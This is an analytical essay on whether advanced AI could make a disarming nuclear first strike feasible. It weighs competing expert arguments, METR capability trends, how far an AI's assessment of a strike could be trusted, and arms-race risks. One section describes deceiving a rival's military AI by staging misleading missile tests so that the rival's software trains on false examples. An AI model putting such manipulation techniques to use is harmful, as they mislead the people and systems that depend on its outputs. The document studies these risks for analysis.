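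He also expects progress in different fields to arrive together, because models that improve at one kind of work usually improve at others. Success in one field would therefore make success in the others more likely. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI speeds up military research as much as he hopes, which would give the attacker a 95 percent chance on each of five tasks. Otherwise, the attacker has a 30 percent chance on each. The overall chance of succeeding at all five is 23 percent, whereas multiplying the average chance for each task, about 50 percent, would give only 3 percent. Even if AI speeds up the research that much, the attack would fail almost a quarter of the time.

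Pimpale relies on missile defence to deal with those failures. He allows two to five years for preparing the strike. The victim would develop countermeasures during that time, but Pimpale expects the attacker's better AI to overcome each one faster than the victim could produce the next.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues more broadly that a state with sole control of AI far more capable than people could gain overwhelming power over its rivals. It doesn't work through the tasks of a disarming strike as Pimpale does, so its argument depends more on how capable the AI becomes.

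### The case that it could not

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) for *Foreign Affairs*. They explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why they expect deterrence to survive.

Some obstacles are physical. AI might help locate a command bunker 700 metres underground, but a nuclear weapon dropped directly on top would probably leave it intact. Defenders can also use countermeasures that need no advanced technology, such as Winter-Levy's example of making mobile launchers drive faster. By the earlier formula, doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area an attacker has to cover.

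Their last argument concerns the certainty a leader would demand. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept without question that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. Many leaders would hesitate, but the argument depends on who is in charge. Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments and countries already at war may be more willing to lose a city or two.

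The two sides disagree less about a sudden leap in AI than about steady progress. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent methods nobody can foresee, and Lalwani says that a very fast takeoff, or rapid jump in AI abilities, could change the calculation. Pimpale says that the current nuclear balance is hard to break and that defenders can usually preserve their ability to retaliate more easily than attackers can prevent retaliation.

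### Time that only some states can use

An intermediate view is that deterrence gives a state time, which is most useful if the state has advanced AI of its own. Suppose a large missile defence takes three years to build. A rival seven months behind in AI, as China may be now, would have AI as good as the attacker's original system for the last 29 months of that period. It could use that AI to design decoys, search its own networks for weaknesses and plan better patrols.

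Russia would gain much less from the same three years, because its AI would probably be several years out of date. It would have to rely on measures that need little AI, such as dispersing launchers and covering roads. Those could still work, but Russia would have more trouble finding out which ones the attacker could already defeat.

A lagging state could also try to slow the leader down. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one state dominance, and call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". Pimpale lists corrupting training data, disrupting supply chains and sabotaging training runs among the options. He thinks these would work only before the leader had trained a sufficiently capable system, and that attacks on data centres would probably start a war.

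### How large and how secret would the lead have to be?

Pimpale deliberately doesn't say how large a lead would be sufficient, so his estimate of two to five years has no fixed starting point. Today's seven-month lead is much shorter than the two-year minimum. But if research sped up tenfold, seven months would produce as much research as almost six years at the old pace.

Faster research would not by itself speed up production. Completing the 1,000 or so launches for an orbital missile defence in seven months would require almost five a day. Software that finds launchers in existing images or detects flaws in an enemy's network could be ready much sooner. A sudden lead would therefore be most useful in image analysis and cyber operations. Winter-Levy also considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, though he doubts they would be enough on their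 own.

Secrecy is also difficult, because the attacker wants to surprise the victim but also wants a missile defence too large to hide. The table uses invented probabilities for an attack on 100 weapons with one warhead each. In every row, half the surviving crews receive no launch order.

| Approach | Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of intercepting each warhead | Warheads that land on average | Chance that none lands |
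|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preparation, no useful missile defence | 0.99 | 0 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Open preparation, victim has dispersed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | under 1% |
| Open preparation, almost perfect missile defence | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 78% |

An attacker that combined the surprise in the first row with the interceptors in the second would escape all damage about 90 percent of the time. This would require the victim to see the interceptors being deployed and still leave its forces at their bases.

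An open lead might succeed without an attack. Pimpale suggests that a state convinced it would lose a nuclear war might give in, which would spare both countries. Winter-Levy doubts that military superiority makes other states obey so easily. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war over issues it cares about more than the United States does. Russia would also have to believe a threat to disarm it, even though the attacker might lose several cities by carrying it out.

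The attacker may also have to defeat more than one arsenal. If China disarmed the United States, the NATO treaty would commit Britain and France to respond, although Pimpale considers it very unclear whether they would. France plans to enlarge its arsenal, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

### How much is AI speeding up research?

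METR, an American research group, measures AI abilities by how long skilled people would need for the tasks that AI systems can complete. Pimpale cites its work as showing that AI systems in 2026 can complete one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. He expects them to handle several-day tasks by the early 2030s.

That forecast looks cautious. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that the length of task that AI can complete half the time had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. If Pimpale's one-hour figure doubled every seven months, it would reach three eight-hour days in about two years and eight months. At the faster rate, it would take 13 months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the test is becoming less useful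 as AI approaches the task lengths that matter here.

AI's ability to complete longer tasks may not speed up weapons research. METR's figures come mainly from software work, and Pimpale calls automated hardware design more speculative because current models are poor at visual and physical reasoning. He also reports that most assessments find AI strong on knowledge but weak on creativity in research. He points to recent discoveries by OpenAI in mathematics and physics, which weaken the objection about creativity. Anthropic is also training its models in electrical engineering.

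However, mathematics is an unusually favourable test because another program can sometimes check a proof within minutes, whereas engineers have to test a new sonar at sea. In the earlier example of a ten-year weapons programme, four years of physical work remained even when design was instant. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. The 2026 evidence therefore supports Pimpale's assumption about software better than his forecast for satellites and interceptors.

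### Can an AI system vouch for the attack?

An attacker can test missiles, sensors and interceptors separately but cannot rehearse the whole strike against a real opponent. A leader might use an AI system to judge whether the parts would work together. Its assessment would be useful only if the leader had good reason to trust it.

Suppose the leader initially believes the attack has a 20 percent chance of succeeding completely, and the system correctly predicts success 95 percent of the time when an attack would succeed. The more often the system also predicts success for attacks that would fail, the less its prediction should reassure the leader. The last column shows how many tests on attacks that would fail the system would have to pass, without a mistake, to show with 95 percent confidence that this error rate is no higher than the rate listed.

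| Failing attacks it wrongly predicts will succeed | Chance of success after a favourable prediction | Tests without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 59 |
| 1% | 96% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | about 3,000 |

No government has even one real disarming strike to test an AI system on. It could test the system in simulations, but if both rely on the same mistaken intelligence, the system could pass every test and still be wrong. A second AI system trained on the same data might repeat the error.

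AI could still make a leader better informed. It could compare the plan with past exercises, search for overlooked weapons and estimate which assumptions matter most. Some of that work would probably lower the leader's confidence by revealing problems that planners had missed. But a leader who already wanted to attack might treat an untested figure of 99.6 percent as if it came from thousands of trials.

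### Deceiving the attacker's AI

The victim might also deceive the attacker's AI. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) examines attacks that disrupt, deny or manipulate AI systems in armed forces and critical infrastructure. It finds that research on AI and strategic stability has concentrated on the benefits of systems that work, with little study of what happens when an enemy interferes with them. That gap matters for Pimpale's argument because his attacker uses AI in nearly every part of the plan.

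Winter-Levy suggests that a country could alter its missile tests when it expects a rival to be watching, so that the rival trains its software on misleading examples of warheads and decoys. A missile brigade could also follow regular routes in peacetime, then use completely different ones in a crisis. Neither method requires breaking into the rival's computers.

Deception could make several of the attacker's systems fail together. Its tracking and missile defence might each fail in 10 percent of attacks. If those failures were independent, both would fail in 1 percent of attacks, but if both systems relied on the same deceived software, both could fail in as many as 10 percent. The leader's forecast that the attack would work might also have come from that software.

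The attacker could reduce this risk by using separately developed systems with different training data. But sharing data and models across projects is one of the main reasons to expect rapid progress on every task, so keeping the systems separate would slow some of that progress. The victim's advantage is also uncertain, because the victim has to guess what the attacker's software responds to, and an attacker with better AI may be good at spotting staged behaviour.

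### Earlier windows of vulnerability

Pimpale's scenario would open a window of vulnerability, a period when one side can threaten the other's forces before the other adapts. Pimpale describes a brief window in the 1950s, when the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union. He also cites a secret American study from 1983, which found that the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos under generous assumptions. If the warheads aimed at each silo had a combined 99 percent chance of destroying it, about 14 silos would have survived on average.

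Winter-Levy cites the US Navy's success in tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War as evidence that a nuclear force can become vulnerable for a time, but says the American advantage was never enough for a disarming strike. These cases show that a state can make progress on several tasks at once and still be unable to disarm its opponent. They are weaker evidence of what a leader would do with a much better chance of success, because no American president of the 1980s had one.

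Moral reluctance may also have restrained leaders. Pimpale counts overcoming the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons, as one of six requirements for an attack. He expects smaller, more accurate warheads to cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which he thinks would make a strike easier to consider. For now, an attack on hundreds of silos would still involve hundreds of large ground bursts.

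### How Chinese researchers see American AI

China already takes the possibility seriously. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chris Buckley, who reviewed the Chinese military studies mentioned earlier for *The New York Times*, also spoke to outside experts. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told him that Beijing thinks AI will make it much harder for its missiles to survive. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security said that the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

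Stanciuc reports that China is also testing AI that could help its missiles evade defences. This fits the intermediate view, since China has the expertise to use AI for its own protection.

China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes a continuing debate among Chinese experts over how seriously AI-enabled conventional weapons threaten China's nuclear forces and how well remote sensing works against submarines. Published studies are an imperfect guide to what leaders believe, because researchers may stress a threat to win support for their work and the most sensitive assessments are presumably secret.

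### Acting on a fear before the capability exists

A government could start preparing to survive a disarming strike without believing that one is possible today. New silos can take longer to build than the attack takes to prepare, so a government that waited for proof could start too late.

China's recent history shows how this can work. Zhang finds in Chinese-language sources that China stopped enlarging its nuclear force in the 1980s once it could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016 they decided how large the new force would be. Zhang argues that they expanded it mainly because they feared American counterforce weapons and missile defences. Some American officials think China instead wants parity or a way to coerce its neighbours.

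If Zhang is right, worry about survival produced a large build-up before today's AI systems existed. AI therefore can't have caused the decision to start it, but could prolong it. Zhang expects the build-up's eventual size to depend heavily on which defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds.

Launch on warning costs less than building new silos and could take effect sooner, but it leaves less time to recognise a false alarm. China Brief reports that China's move towards launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process warning data. The Chinese experts who worry about American AI also see weaknesses in relying on China's. An attacker who manipulated the warning data might delay a launch, as Pimpale hopes, or might cause one.

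Confusion over who was responsible would make such a crisis worse. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from participants in a US–China dialogue that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Even interference that was not part of a disarming strike could look like the start of one.

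Pimpale expects fear of a future strike to encourage larger arsenals, faster decisions and attacks on rivals' satellites and AI industries, even if nobody completes the weapons. Perry World House finds that nuclear states are already investing in deterrence rather than cooperation, though it thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be more promising than other kinds of arms control. Pimpale sees a serious obstacle to a treaty between the state leading in AI and one falling behind. The leader would want concessions in return for holding back, and if its lead kept growing, it could later break the agreement and demand more.
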